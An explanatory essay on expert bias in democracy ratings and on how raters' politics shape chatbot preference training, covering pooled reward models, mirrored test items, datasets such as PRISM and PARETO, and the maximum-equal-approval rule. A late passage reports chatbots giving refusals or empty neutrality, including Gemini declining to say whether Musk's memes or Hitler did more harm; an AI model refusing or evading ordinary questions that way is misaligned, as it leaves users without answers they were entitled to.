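Many political scientists believe that democracy has been declining around the world, and much of the evidence comes from expert scores. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2023) compared those scores with indicators that need less judgment, such as how often incumbents lose elections. The objective indicators showed little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. The gap may exist because a gloomy mood led experts to mark countries down, or because leaders had turned to subtler ways of undermining democracy that election results don't capture.

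Little and Meng suggested that alarm in the media might be influencing experts, many of whom live in the United States. Gorokhovskaia (2024), in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, disputes this on behalf of Freedom House, an American organisation that also rates countries. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* examined 19 waves of surveys in which academic experts and members of the public rated American democracy. It found no sign of such a bias, including among experts who had also worked for V-Dem, but its authors say they could not test the hypothesis directly.

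In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, V-Dem researchers Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) came closer to a direct test. They surveyed 334 of the project's experts, about a fifth of those eligible. Of those surveyed, 88% thought that global democracy had declined over the past decade. The researchers asked a random half about the world first, so that these experts would have the global decline in mind when they assessed their own country.

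| Average view of the past decade (0 = substantial decline, 1 = substantial improvement) | Own country first | World first |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy in the expert's country | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Restaurant quality in the expert's country | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Only the difference for restaurants was statistically significant. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that thinking about the world made experts gloomier about local matters in general but not about their own subject. That is encouraging, but the evidence is not strong. The 95% interval for the effect on democracy runs from −0.11 to 0.02, which doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one on restaurants. Changing the order of two questions is also a much weaker influence than years of alarming news.

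The researchers then compared the experts' opinions with the scores they had already given. On the items in V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, which covers courts and civil liberties as well as elections, these experts had lowered their countries' scores by an average of 0.03 between 2012 and 2023, on a scale where 1 is the full distance from the top grade to the bottom. The average score change was about 0.09 higher among experts with the most optimistic view of the world's past decade than among those with the most pessimistic view.

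Marquardt and colleagues consider that link too small to matter much. It is small compared with the differences between countries, but so is the average decline. The experts' average view of the world was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it had been a neutral 0.5, the same relationship would predict scores about 0.03 higher (0.09 × (0.5 − 0.18)), which is the entire average decline among these experts. The decline may still be real. An expert who has watched democracy weaken at home has good reason to feel worse about the world, and the scores were more closely linked to experts' views of their own country. But the survey results allow for more bias in small average changes than Marquardt and colleagues suggest.

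Large changes are harder to explain this way. In its 2026 edition, V-Dem lowered the United States from 0.75 to 0.57 on the liberal democracy index, by far the largest one-year fall in the country's history. The range around the new score, 0.51 to 0.62, reflects disagreement and random error among the experts but wouldn't reveal a bias they all shared. Most of the fall came from items on limits to presidential power, the rule of law and free expression. Experts did not score the election items again, because 2025 was not an election year. Whether or not the experts were right, an indicator based on election results would have missed most of what they reported.

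The two camps disagree less about the global trend than they seem to. V-Dem says that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015, although more had declined than improved. In their reply to critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng say they wanted to start a debate about measurement, not to settle how democracy had changed.

V-Dem's experts don't record the facts behind their grades. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* gives the example of Ukraine, where V-Dem showed a decline under a government that held relatively free elections and didn't arrest opposition leaders. The experts may have been reacting to separatist rule in the east or to the closure of Russian television channels, but readers "can only guess". In *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Maerz and Weidmann propose that an AI model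 compile referenced background information for the experts to check. Letting models assign the grades would be riskier. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* found that one model consistently scored countries as less democratic than they were, and that another scored almost all of them as more democratic.

### What AI developers can borrow

A company that has people score chatbot answers could give every rater the same set of invented answers, mixed into their ordinary work. If southern raters score these lower than northern raters do, the company can estimate how much stricter they are and adjust their other scores. Comparisons between two answers need this adjustment less, because a rater is equally strict with both. Pemstein and colleagues are considering paired comparisons for V-Dem too. But neither method removes a rater's preference for one side. Raters have no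 reason to favour either party in an imaginary country, so their scores for invented answers about one don't show which side they prefer in a real conflict.

To measure that preference, the company needs mirrored items, which are two versions of a text with the sides swapped. One might describe a northern patrol boat ramming a southern fishing boat, and the other a southern patrol boat ramming a northern fishing boat, in otherwise identical words. The company tests its raters with these pairs, much as developers test chatbots with similar pairs of prompts.

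In the earlier model of slant, which uses a scale from 1 to 9 with 5 as fair, a northern rater scores a text with real slant *s* at *s* − *a*. Swapping the sides turns the slant into 10 − *s*, so she scores the mirrored version at 10 − *s* − *a*. The two scores add up to 10 − 2*a*, whatever the real slant is. If she gives the original a 4 and the mirrored version a 2, then *a* is (10 − 6) / 2 = 2 and the real slant of the original is 6. Without mirrored items, the company would have needed a text whose slant it already knew to find *a*.

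A rater who sees both versions may notice the trick and make her answers consistent. The company can avoid this by showing each version to a random half of the raters from each side, which measures each side's average bias but not any one person's. The incident also has to be equally believable in both versions. If only the north has a navy, or if its boats have rammed others before, southern and northern raters may judge the two versions differently for good reasons. For the same reason, a company can't swap the names in a true account of who fired first, because one version would be false.

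Source labels are easier to deal with because the company can hide which model wrote an answer and which newspaper the answer drew on, unless the rater has to judge whether the source is reliable. To measure how much a label matters, the company can assign labels at random, as Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer did. But it cannot hide the names of the two sides, because the rater has to know who is accused of what.

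## Training on preferences when the raters' politics are known

A company can use mirrored items to find out which side its raters favour and by how much. It still has to combine their judgments to train one chatbot, and standard preference training does this with a formula that ignores who the raters are.

Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to the question of who started the border war. Answer A leaves out the monitors' finding that northern guns fired first. Answer B reports the finding and blames the north for everything that followed. Answer C reports it alongside both governments' accounts. Sixty raters side with the north and rank the answers A, C, B. Forty side with the south and rank them B, C, A, so C, the compromise, is everyone's second choice.

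### How pooled training treats two camps

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a rater will choose the first:

P(a beats b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

Here *u* is an answer's score. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by one point wins 73% of the time. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose A over B, and each would make the same choice every time. The formula still gives each rater about a 60% chance of choosing A.

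| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.27 |
| C | 40% | 60% | – | 50% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 40% | 40% | −0.27 |

The reward model scores A highest, so the last step of training pushes the chatbot towards A, which omits the finding and is the southern raters' last choice.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooled training ranks answers by their average win rate. This amounts to the Borda count, in which voters give each answer points according to its rank. With two points for a first place and one for a second, A gets 120 points, C gets 100 and B gets 80. The two methods agree because the best-fitting scores correctly predict each answer's average win rate, and an answer with a higher predicted average must have a higher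 score. The proof assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair equally often, so a real reward model will only approximate the result.

If the company instead recruits 50 raters from each side, they split evenly on every pair of answers, so all three answers get 100 points and the same score. The records look as they would if all 100 raters had tossed coins. Equal recruitment stops the north from outvoting the south, but it doesn't make pooled training choose the compromise.

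A rule that protects the worse-off camp does choose C. The company averages each camp's points separately and picks the answer whose lower average is highest. A gives the southern raters 0, B gives the northern raters 0, and C gives both camps 1, so C wins whatever the sizes of the camps. Equal approval, one of the four meanings of "balanced", would also favour C here.

However, rankings do not show how good a compromise C is. Suppose each rater's satisfaction is 10 with a first choice, 0 with a last choice and 9 with C. Average satisfaction is then 6 for A, 4 for B and 9 for C. If each rater's satisfaction with C is instead 1, its average falls to 1, but the raters make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average satisfaction from comparisons alone. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot has mostly well-off users who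 would mildly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. Following that preference would remove information that a minority badly needs.

### Extra drafts and dishonest rankings

The Borda count also makes the result depend on which drafts the raters see. Suppose the pool of 100 raters, 60 of whom prefer A to B, also sees two clumsier versions of B, which every rater places just below B. B now wins 80% of its comparisons on average, because it beats both clumsier versions every time, while A still wins 60%. B gets the highest score even though most raters prefer A to it. A model that writes many drafts in one side's style can therefore change which answer wins without any change in the raters.

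Raters can also change the result by lying. If the 40 southern raters pretend to rank C above B, their real first choice, C gets 140 points and beats A, their last choice, which gets 120. The northern raters could respond by pretending to rank C last, which would make A the winner again. But if the southern raters then went back to their honest ranking, B would win with 140 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have this incentive to lie whenever a company pools their choices. Most paid raters know too little about the other raters to plan this, but a government that instructs a whole group of them might manage it.

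### Models trained on liberal or conservative ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained otherwise identical models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five chatbot answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. All the prompts were about gender. The answers came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter or as a believer in patriarchy.

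Conservatives gave ratings about 27% higher than liberals did for both emotional awareness and sensitivity. The two groups did not differ reliably on toxicity, stereotyping or helpfulness. Raters within each group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives.

The researchers then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each group. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on the raters' preferences without a separate reward model.

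| Models compared | Quality scored | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative raters | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male raters | Toxicity | −0.035 |

The researchers describe the first difference as five percentage points. This is sizeable, because training on everybody's emotional-awareness ratings raised the score by only 0.083 compared with an untrained model. Conservatives had rated the answers as more emotionally aware, yet the model trained on their ratings scored lower. A likely explanation is that more lenient ratings changed the model less during training.

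GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, did the scoring, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The experiment shows that the raters' politics affected the model, but the judgment that the liberal-trained model was *better* depends on the standards of GPT-4o-mini and those experts. Only 19% of the participants placed themselves on the conservative side, and the study combined American and German conservatives. None of the prompts concerned a conflict to which the raters were parties.

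The researchers also compared ways of combining ratings when people disagreed, as they did on 85% of the answers.

| How the researchers combined the ratings | Fall in toxicity compared with an untrained model |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | 0.229 |
| Took the majority vote | 0.158 |
| Used only the first rater | 0.146 |
| Used only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

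Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that companies should preserve it, but their figures support a narrower conclusion. Averaging reduces each answer to one rating, as a majority vote does, yet it performed about as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting lost information that averaging kept, but the experiment gives little reason to think that storing each dissenting opinion adds much more. The last row may mostly reflect a shortage of data, since raters agreed fully on only about 260 of the 1,761 answers. Also, most people want less toxicity, whereas northerners and southerners want different answers.

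### Two public datasets and what they leave out

Researchers who want to repeat such experiments on a political conflict need preference data that records which side each rater is on. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) comes close. Kirk and colleagues asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and score the answers on a slider. Participants were asked to hold six conversations each, two of them about something controversial. They did so between 22 November and 22 December 2023, early in the Gaza war, and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict became one of the main topics.

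Participants also gave their age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion, and countries of birth and residence, and described their values in their own words. The survey had no questions about their party or their position on any issue, so nobody can reliably sort the conversations about Gaza by side. Religion and birthplace are only rough substitutes. Because participants wrote their own prompts, a supporter of Israel and a supporter of the Palestinians would rarely have scored the same answer.

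PRISM shows how much the choice of raters can affect a model's ranking. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by different groups' scores, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, and one of Meta's Llama models fell seven among those in Asia. Some of this movement is noise, because different random samples of 100 people often ranked different models first.

In another test, the researchers let a sample of Americans choose one model for everyone. Samples made up only of men tended to choose a model that suited the wider population less well. As in the 60:40 example, an all-white sample of 100 chose models that did slightly better for the population on average than those a representative sample chose, but left non-white participants worse off. No model was the favourite in more than 45% of the conversations it appeared in.

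Participants also gave higher scores to longer answers and lower scores to refusals. They marked down statements such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", though less severely than refusals. These features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. But when two evenly matched camps cancel each other out, even a small shared preference for length could determine which answer about the war ranks first.

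Community Alignment is larger and records raters' politics. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected its 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts. The researchers told raters to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want, which avoids the usual uncertainty about whether raters are applying guidelines or their own values.

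The researchers excluded politics, hate speech and human rights from the prompts they wrote. Raters could raise politics in their own prompts, and the instructions mentioned it as a possible topic. But other raters would not normally have judged the answers to those prompts, so the dataset is a poor source of direct comparisons between left-wing and right-wing raters on a political question.

The study also shows why demographic quotas may not produce political balance. The researchers selected subsets of raters that came close to target shares for age, gender and ethnicity. The age and gender targets reflected each country's users of generative AI, not its whole population. The researchers recorded political orientation but did not balance it.

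| American raters | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample of 672 | 32.8% | 16.8% |
| Demographically balanced subset of 350 | 33.7% | 14.5% |

Balancing the demographics left the sample slightly more lopsided politically than before.

Zhang and colleagues found that 21 language models answered everyday English prompts similarly, favouring secular values and self-expression. When a model wrote four independent drafts, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking one model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

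The researchers then tried to train a small Llama model to favour traditional values, with an AI judge choosing the preferred drafts. The trained model's answers were more traditional than the original's only 49% of the time when the drafts were independent, no better than chance, but 81% of the time when the drafts were deliberately varied. Recruiting southern raters will achieve little if every draft they see follows the northern account. Varied drafts solve that problem, but the company must then decide how many drafts of each kind to include, and that decision can change the winner under pooled training.

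### How much a rater's identity explains

Studies of abusive language had linked ratings to raters' beliefs before chatbots were widespread. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that more conservative raters, and those who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. A company could not correct for this by making every conservative rating stricter, because that would offset the first tendency but worsen the second.

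In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) analysed the judgments of 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Judging the same comments, women wanted 33% removed and men 30%, while Asian participants wanted 39% removed and Black participants 35%. These estimates adjust for political affiliation, so party does not explain the differences.

Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators and measured how much the toxicity perceived by each group would fall. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women shrank from 22.5% to 12%. The simulation did not use any platform's actual rules. Part of the effect would be automatic if a simulated moderator's own toxicity ratings counted towards her group's total.

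Sirotkina built a classifier that predicts which groups will view a political image more favourably. She trained it on about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 images by 5,575 American adults, surveyed in four waves between 2022 and 2025. The groups that disagree vary from image to image, so the classifier considers combinations such as Democratic women and Republican men. Sirotkina applied it to protest photographs that an earlier project had scored for violence. The photographs with higher violence scores were also those that the classifier predicted Republicans and conservatives would view more favourably.

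*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) seems to conflict with all this. The researchers combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had rated texts for qualities such as offensiveness and politeness, and trained Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to predict each person's ratings. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an identification number.

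Demographics somewhat improved predictions for raters whose earlier ratings the model had seen, and the rater's ID number improved them much more. Neither made any real difference for new raters. The researchers found that the improvement from demographics came mainly from people with a unique combination of characteristics. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her. The model had learned how particular people rate, but little about how women or graduates rate as groups.

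These results are compatible because knowing which side raters are on can help little in predicting one rater's label but a lot in predicting the majority vote of a large group. Suppose 55% of northerners and 45% of southerners call an answer balanced. Knowing a rater's side raises the chance of guessing her label from 50% to 55% and explains only 1% of the variation in labels. But if the company takes a majority vote of 1,001 randomly chosen northerners, the answer will be labeled balanced about 99.9% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the same number of southerners.

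Orlikowski and colleagues also did not test politics, but they cite research in which attitudes to the subject of the text mattered more than demographics. Rough calculations support this. The gap between women and men in Chen and Lee's data explains about 0.1% of the variation in individual decisions. In Hansen and Kim's review of the hostile media effect, the average correlation between a person's side and their rating was 0.296, so side explains about 9% of the variation. With two groups of equal size, a gap as large as the one in the Beirut study would explain more than half. The studies used different scales, so these percentages are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a rater's side in a bitter conflict predicts their ratings far better than the characteristics that datasets usually record.

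### Recording where raters stand

A company can start by asking raters about the conflict itself. In the Beirut study, researchers asked students how much responsibility Israel bore for the massacre. A similar question about the border war would show which side raters are on better than their nationality. The company should also ask about personal ties, which mattered more than sympathies in the study of the UPS strike.

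Such a record is dangerous for raters who fear their government. An identification number is safer, though not anonymous, and it lets the company link one person's choices across many questions. In the evenly split pool, individual comparisons look random, but linked comparisons reveal two groups that consistently make opposite choices. Community Notes, the system on X that adds context to posts, likewise uses past ratings to infer which raters usually disagree with each other.

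Companies that have already discarded this information can still look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which was which. An ordinary reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one in 25% of cases designed to trick a chatbot. Using the low end of each range, one version of the new model did so in 13%, and it was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. In the border-war example, using the low end might favour C, because neither camp ranks it last. But the method can't identify who disagrees, and with an evenly split pool it would have no basis for telling C from A.

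### Quotas by side

Quotas based on raters' political positions would correct the imbalance that demographic quotas missed in Community Alignment. The company must still choose between equal and proportional numbers of raters from each group. In Chen and Lee's simulation, proportional representation did not protect every group equally. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users were less protected than others until they made up about 40% of the moderators, or about 70% when five moderators decided by majority vote.

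Equal quotas also give anyone outside the two camps unusual power. If the company adds one such rater to the 50:50 pool, her ranking alone determines the order of the three answers, so her sources of news about the war matter a great deal.

### A reward model for each camp

Training a separate reward model on each camp's choices keeps the larger camp from outweighing the smaller one simply because it has more raters. It also forces the company to choose openly how to combine the two models, for example by protecting the worse-off camp. To do this, the company needs to know each rater's side and collect enough comparisons from both.

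The two models' scores can't be compared directly, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every southern score would change none of the southern model's predictions, so a northern 2 and a southern 2 don't mean equal satisfaction. The company could measure every score relative to a reference answer that both camps have judged, but one point might still represent a stronger feeling in one camp than in the other.

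Near-unanimity within a camp makes this worse. If every northern rater chooses A over C, a larger gap between the scores for A and C always fits the data better, so there is no best finite gap. Developers add a penalty that keeps scores small, so the size of the gap depends partly on the penalty. Using ranks instead of scores avoids the problem but discards all information about how strongly raters feel.

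Protecting the worse-off camp can also reward it for refusing to compromise. If northern raters give the lowest possible score to any answer that mentions the monitors' finding, the rule may select a vaguer answer that omits it. The rule is based only on how satisfied each camp is, so the company needs a separate check on the facts.

### Asking raters to state their standpoint

A rater's position may matter for some answers but not others. Arzberger and colleagues therefore had 30 online workers rate the fairness of short texts and, with each rating, mark the words that had influenced them and say which parts of their identity or experience seemed relevant. If a southern rater wrote that she objected to "liberated" because soldiers had evicted her aunt, a developer would learn much more than from a record listing her as "southern, female, aged 42".

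The workers gave detailed reasons, and some acknowledged the limits of their own viewpoint. But the method is slow. The introduction and two rounds of rating took 32 minutes on average, or about £2.40 per round at £9 an hour. Some workers also found it emotionally demanding to disclose personal experiences, and people living through a war may find it harder still.

Asking raters to reflect on their judgments can also change them. Arzberger and colleagues report that reflection sometimes changed a worker's view, and Munir and colleagues found in an experiment that people who first discussed their own experience rated posts as more harmful. A company could ask for the rating first and the explanation second, let the rater revise the rating, and store both versions. It could save money by asking for explanations only where the two camps' labels differ.

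## American partisans and company tests judge chatbots

In two American studies, researchers showed people on both sides the same answers to political questions and recorded where each person stood. The results show how opposing camps judge the same answer, which PRISM and Community Alignment can't show. OpenAI and Anthropic also test their chatbots for political bias, but they have an AI model do the judging.

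### Which party an answer favours

In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, of Dartmouth College and Stanford University, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. Each question offered two policies, such as raising the federal minimum wage significantly or keeping it at its current level. The researchers showed Americans pairs of answers without the models' names and asked whether each answer favoured Democrats or Republicans. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 judgments, or 18 each.

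Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven. People saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which came closest to neutral. One model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty because human life is always valuable, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

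The slant also varied by topic. Shibu (2025) reports in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* that people saw a left-leaning slant in answers from OpenAI's o3 on 27 topics. They saw no slant in answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 on 21 topics, a left-leaning slant on six and a right-leaning slant on three.

The Democrats' judgments are the stronger evidence, because partisans tend to overlook a slant in their own favour because of the hostile media effect. If Democrats see one anyway, it is probably there. But they still judged slant against what Americans in 2025 considered the middle. An argument against the death penalty, for example, sounds left-wing in the United States but unremarkable in countries that abolished it decades ago.

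When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and people saw less slant in them. The change was largest among Republicans. People also thought the neutral answers were better and said they were more likely to use a model that wrote them. Andrew Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* describes a second round in late summer 2025, in which Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers highest for quality, above answers that favoured their own party. Partisans therefore don't seem to want a chatbot that simply agrees with them. However, the same people rated slant and quality, and someone who likes an answer may be more likely to call it neutral.

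Judging which party an answer favours doesn't show whether it is useful or true. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal favours neither party but helps nobody. Andrew Hall gives a 2024 example of neutrality taken too far, in which a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done society more harm, and Gemini left it to each individual to decide.

### Two sides for every issue

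Stray and colleagues asked whether people on each side of an issue approved of an answer. They assigned sides by people's views on the issue rather than by party. For example, before reading an answer about abortion, participants said whether abortion should be legal or illegal in all or most cases. Each participant gave a position on four of the 20 issues, and most took the conservative side on some and the liberal side on others. Views on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to whether a person leaned left or right overall, so party would have been a poor guide to people's positions on those issues.

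For each issue, the researchers adapted ten questions, nearly all from Reddit posts, that ranged from neutral to strongly slanted. They collected eight answers to each question, each about 150 words long. Five were the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama, written with minimal instructions. GPT also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave the two sides paragraphs of equal length.

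Participants read one randomly chosen answer on each of their four issues, without knowing which model had written it, and said how much they agreed with seven statements about it, such as "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted agreement to a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree". They published the 208,152 ratings from 7,434 participants as a dataset called PARETO.

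### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues define the politically neutral answer as the one with maximum equal approval. Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' average approval of answer *y* to question *x*. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, P(x), if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral answer, y*, is the one on the frontier with the least imbalance:

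y* = arg min f(s₁(x, y), s₂(x, y)), for y in P(x)

Here "arg min" means the answer with the smallest *f*, where *f* measures imbalance. For *f*, the researchers mainly used the absolute difference, |s₁ − s₂|. The table applies the rule to their averages over all 20 issues.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | Yes |
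| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 | Yes |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | Yes |
| GPT, for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 | No |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | No |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.11 | No |

Grok's default answer and the balanced answer have the same gap between liberal and conservative scores, but both sides score the balanced answer 0.08 higher. If neutrality were measured only by the gap, the two answers would count as equally neutral, and a blank page that both sides disliked equally would get a perfect score. GPT's default answer is on the frontier, because liberals like any answer less if conservatives like it more, but its gap is 0.12. The balanced answer scores 0.03 lower than GPT's default among liberals and 0.08 higher among conservatives.

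The researchers applied the rule to each issue separately. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and won on 12. Grok's default was on the frontier for one issue and never won.

In theory, how *f* measures imbalance hardly matters. If small changes of wording shift approval by small amounts, the frontier is a continuous line along which one side's approval rises only as the other's falls. The line runs from answers that the first side prefers to answers that the second side prefers, so it crosses the line of equal approval exactly once. At that point the gap is zero and the less satisfied side is as satisfied as it can be, so a rule that protects the worse-off side leads to the same point.

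When there are only a few answers to choose from, the measures can lead to different choices. Suppose one answer about the border war scores 0.70 with the north and 0.58 with the south, and another scores 0.60 and 0.75. The first has the smaller gap (0.12 against 0.15), but the second scores higher with its less satisfied side (0.60 against 0.58). In the PARETO data, the choice of measure made little difference.

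Small samples are a bigger problem. Each of the 1,600 answers had about 19 readers, nine or ten from each side, so the researchers pooled the ten questions on each issue and compared types of answer rather than individual texts. Each type still had only about 93 readers per side on each issue. If individual scores vary by about 0.3, the margin of error on a gap is roughly 0.09, so some of the closer wins were probably due to chance. Chance is very unlikely to explain why one type of answer won on 12 of the 20 issues.

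### What balance costs

On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. A score of 0.60 is modest approval, less than halfway from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree". But people gave only about 0.75 even to answers written for their own side, and each side rated the balanced answer just 0.06 lower on average. Agreement that the answer was fair fell by no more than 2%.

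On some issues, partisans approved of the balanced answer much less than of the answer written for their side. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower on abortion, and liberals' approval was 14% lower on moving money from the police to social services. The balanced answers gave both sides equal space, and Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people's dislike of seeing the other side included at all. One opponent of school vouchers wrote, "There are not two sides of this coin".

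Complaints of false balance were rarer than that remark might suggest. The researchers used a GPT model to sort the comments of people who had given an answer very low scores. Such complaints appeared in 10% of these comments on balanced answers and 6% of those on default answers. But very low scores made up 4% of the ratings of balanced answers and 7% of those of default answers, so the complaint came up in about four of every thousand ratings for both kinds. People with milder objections may have had the same complaint, but the researchers did not sort their comments.

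### Who represents a side

The rule averages each side separately, so a larger side can't outvote a smaller one, as it can in pooled training. The result still depends on who represents each side. Stray and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, and set quotas of 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals. Conservatives were harder to recruit, so the researchers raised their pay from $2.25 to $3.00. They set no quota for how strongly people held their position on an issue.

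Suppose southern moderates score a compromise about the border war at 0.7 and southern hardliners score it at 0.2. A southern group of 80 moderates and 20 hardliners gives it an average score of 0.60. With 20 moderates and 80 hardliners, the average falls to 0.30 and the rule will favor an answer that suits the south better, so a side gains by sending its least satisfied members.

Someone also has to decide what the sides are. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that this can be contested and suggest using public opinion data to find the sides. The method they propose selects *k* positions to represent *n* people and guarantees representation to any like-minded group of at least n/k people. That guarantee may be too weak for a war between unequal populations. If researchers survey 800 northerners and 200 southerners and look for two positions, only a group of 500 or more is guaranteed one. To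 guarantee the southerners a position, *k* would have to be at least five, and the other four positions might then all be northern.

Equal approval can also seem unfair when one side is much more powerful. Stray and colleagues reply that the weaker side is often the smaller one, which their rule protects from being outvoted. They add that openly favouring one side would drive the other to other sources of information, and that the two sides often disagree about which is weaker. They accept that one side's approval should perhaps count for more in some conflicts, but leave that question to later work.

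### Facts that one side dislikes

The 20 issues were questions of value, but a war also raises questions of fact. For factual questions, equal approval has the same weakness as the rule that protects the worse-off camp. If northerners give low enough scores to answers that mention the monitors' log, a vaguer answer that omits it can win.

Stray and colleagues expect their rule to encourage accuracy, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. They also suspect that most factual disputes are about which sources to trust. In the border war, southerners would object to an answer that omits the log, but northerners might object just as strongly to one that includes it, and the rule doesn't distinguish justified objections from unjustified ones. The researchers treat the effect on accuracy as an open empirical question.

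They also defend including harmful ideas that many people hold, arguing that a faction shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. They would make an exception for incitement to imminent violence, but this would be hard to apply in a war, where each side's policy is violent and its supporters consider the violence justified.

### A camp that withholds approval

A side can also gain by being hard to please. Suppose northern raters lower their score for every answer by 0.30.

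| Answer | Honest scores (north, south) | Gap | Scores after the north marks down | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the south | 0.50, 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Compromise | 0.65, 0.65 | 0 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Favours the north | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |

All three answers stay on the frontier, but the answer that favours the north now wins instead of the compromise. If southerners retaliate by marking everything down by the same amount, the compromise wins again, but all the scores are lower.

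The northerners can have this effect without seeing every answer or coordinating over particular ones. They can even have it honestly, if they distrust AI more than southerners do or are stricter with every text. Stray and colleagues recognised that one side might distrust AI more, but there is little sign of it in their data. Conservatives and liberals gave almost the same score as each other to answers written for their own side (0.74 and 0.75) and to answers written for the other side (0.47 and 0.48). The participants also had little to gain from marking answers down, since they were not choosing what a chatbot would tell the public.

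A company could correct for strictness by subtracting each side's average score from its ratings before comparing the two sides. In the example, the compromise would then win again. But the correction would also hide a justified grievance, because a side may give every answer a low score when every answer is slanted against it.

### From American politics to a war

Stray and colleagues took their idea of neutrality partly from the study of mediation, where a neutral party tries to keep the trust of both sides. They cite the Red Cross's work in Yemen and note that a mediator with close ties to the conflict can sometimes succeed without being neutral. Their experiment took place entirely in the United States, and they call for tests in other countries.

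Most of the study's participants disagreed with different people on different issues, so two opponents on gun control might agree about taxes. In a war, the same two groups usually oppose each other on every question, and an answer that includes the other side's case may be defending the people who killed a rater's relatives. Abortion is perhaps the closest of the 20 issues to this, because its opponents regard it as killing, and conservatives' approval of the balanced answer fell by 26% on that issue.

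### Tests with a model as the judge

Harrison describes large surveys of users as too expensive to run regularly. The 7,434 PARETO participants each received $2.25 to $3.00, for a total of about $17,000 to $22,000 before the platform's fees. A large AI company could easily afford that once, but repeating it for every new model, country and language would cost far more.

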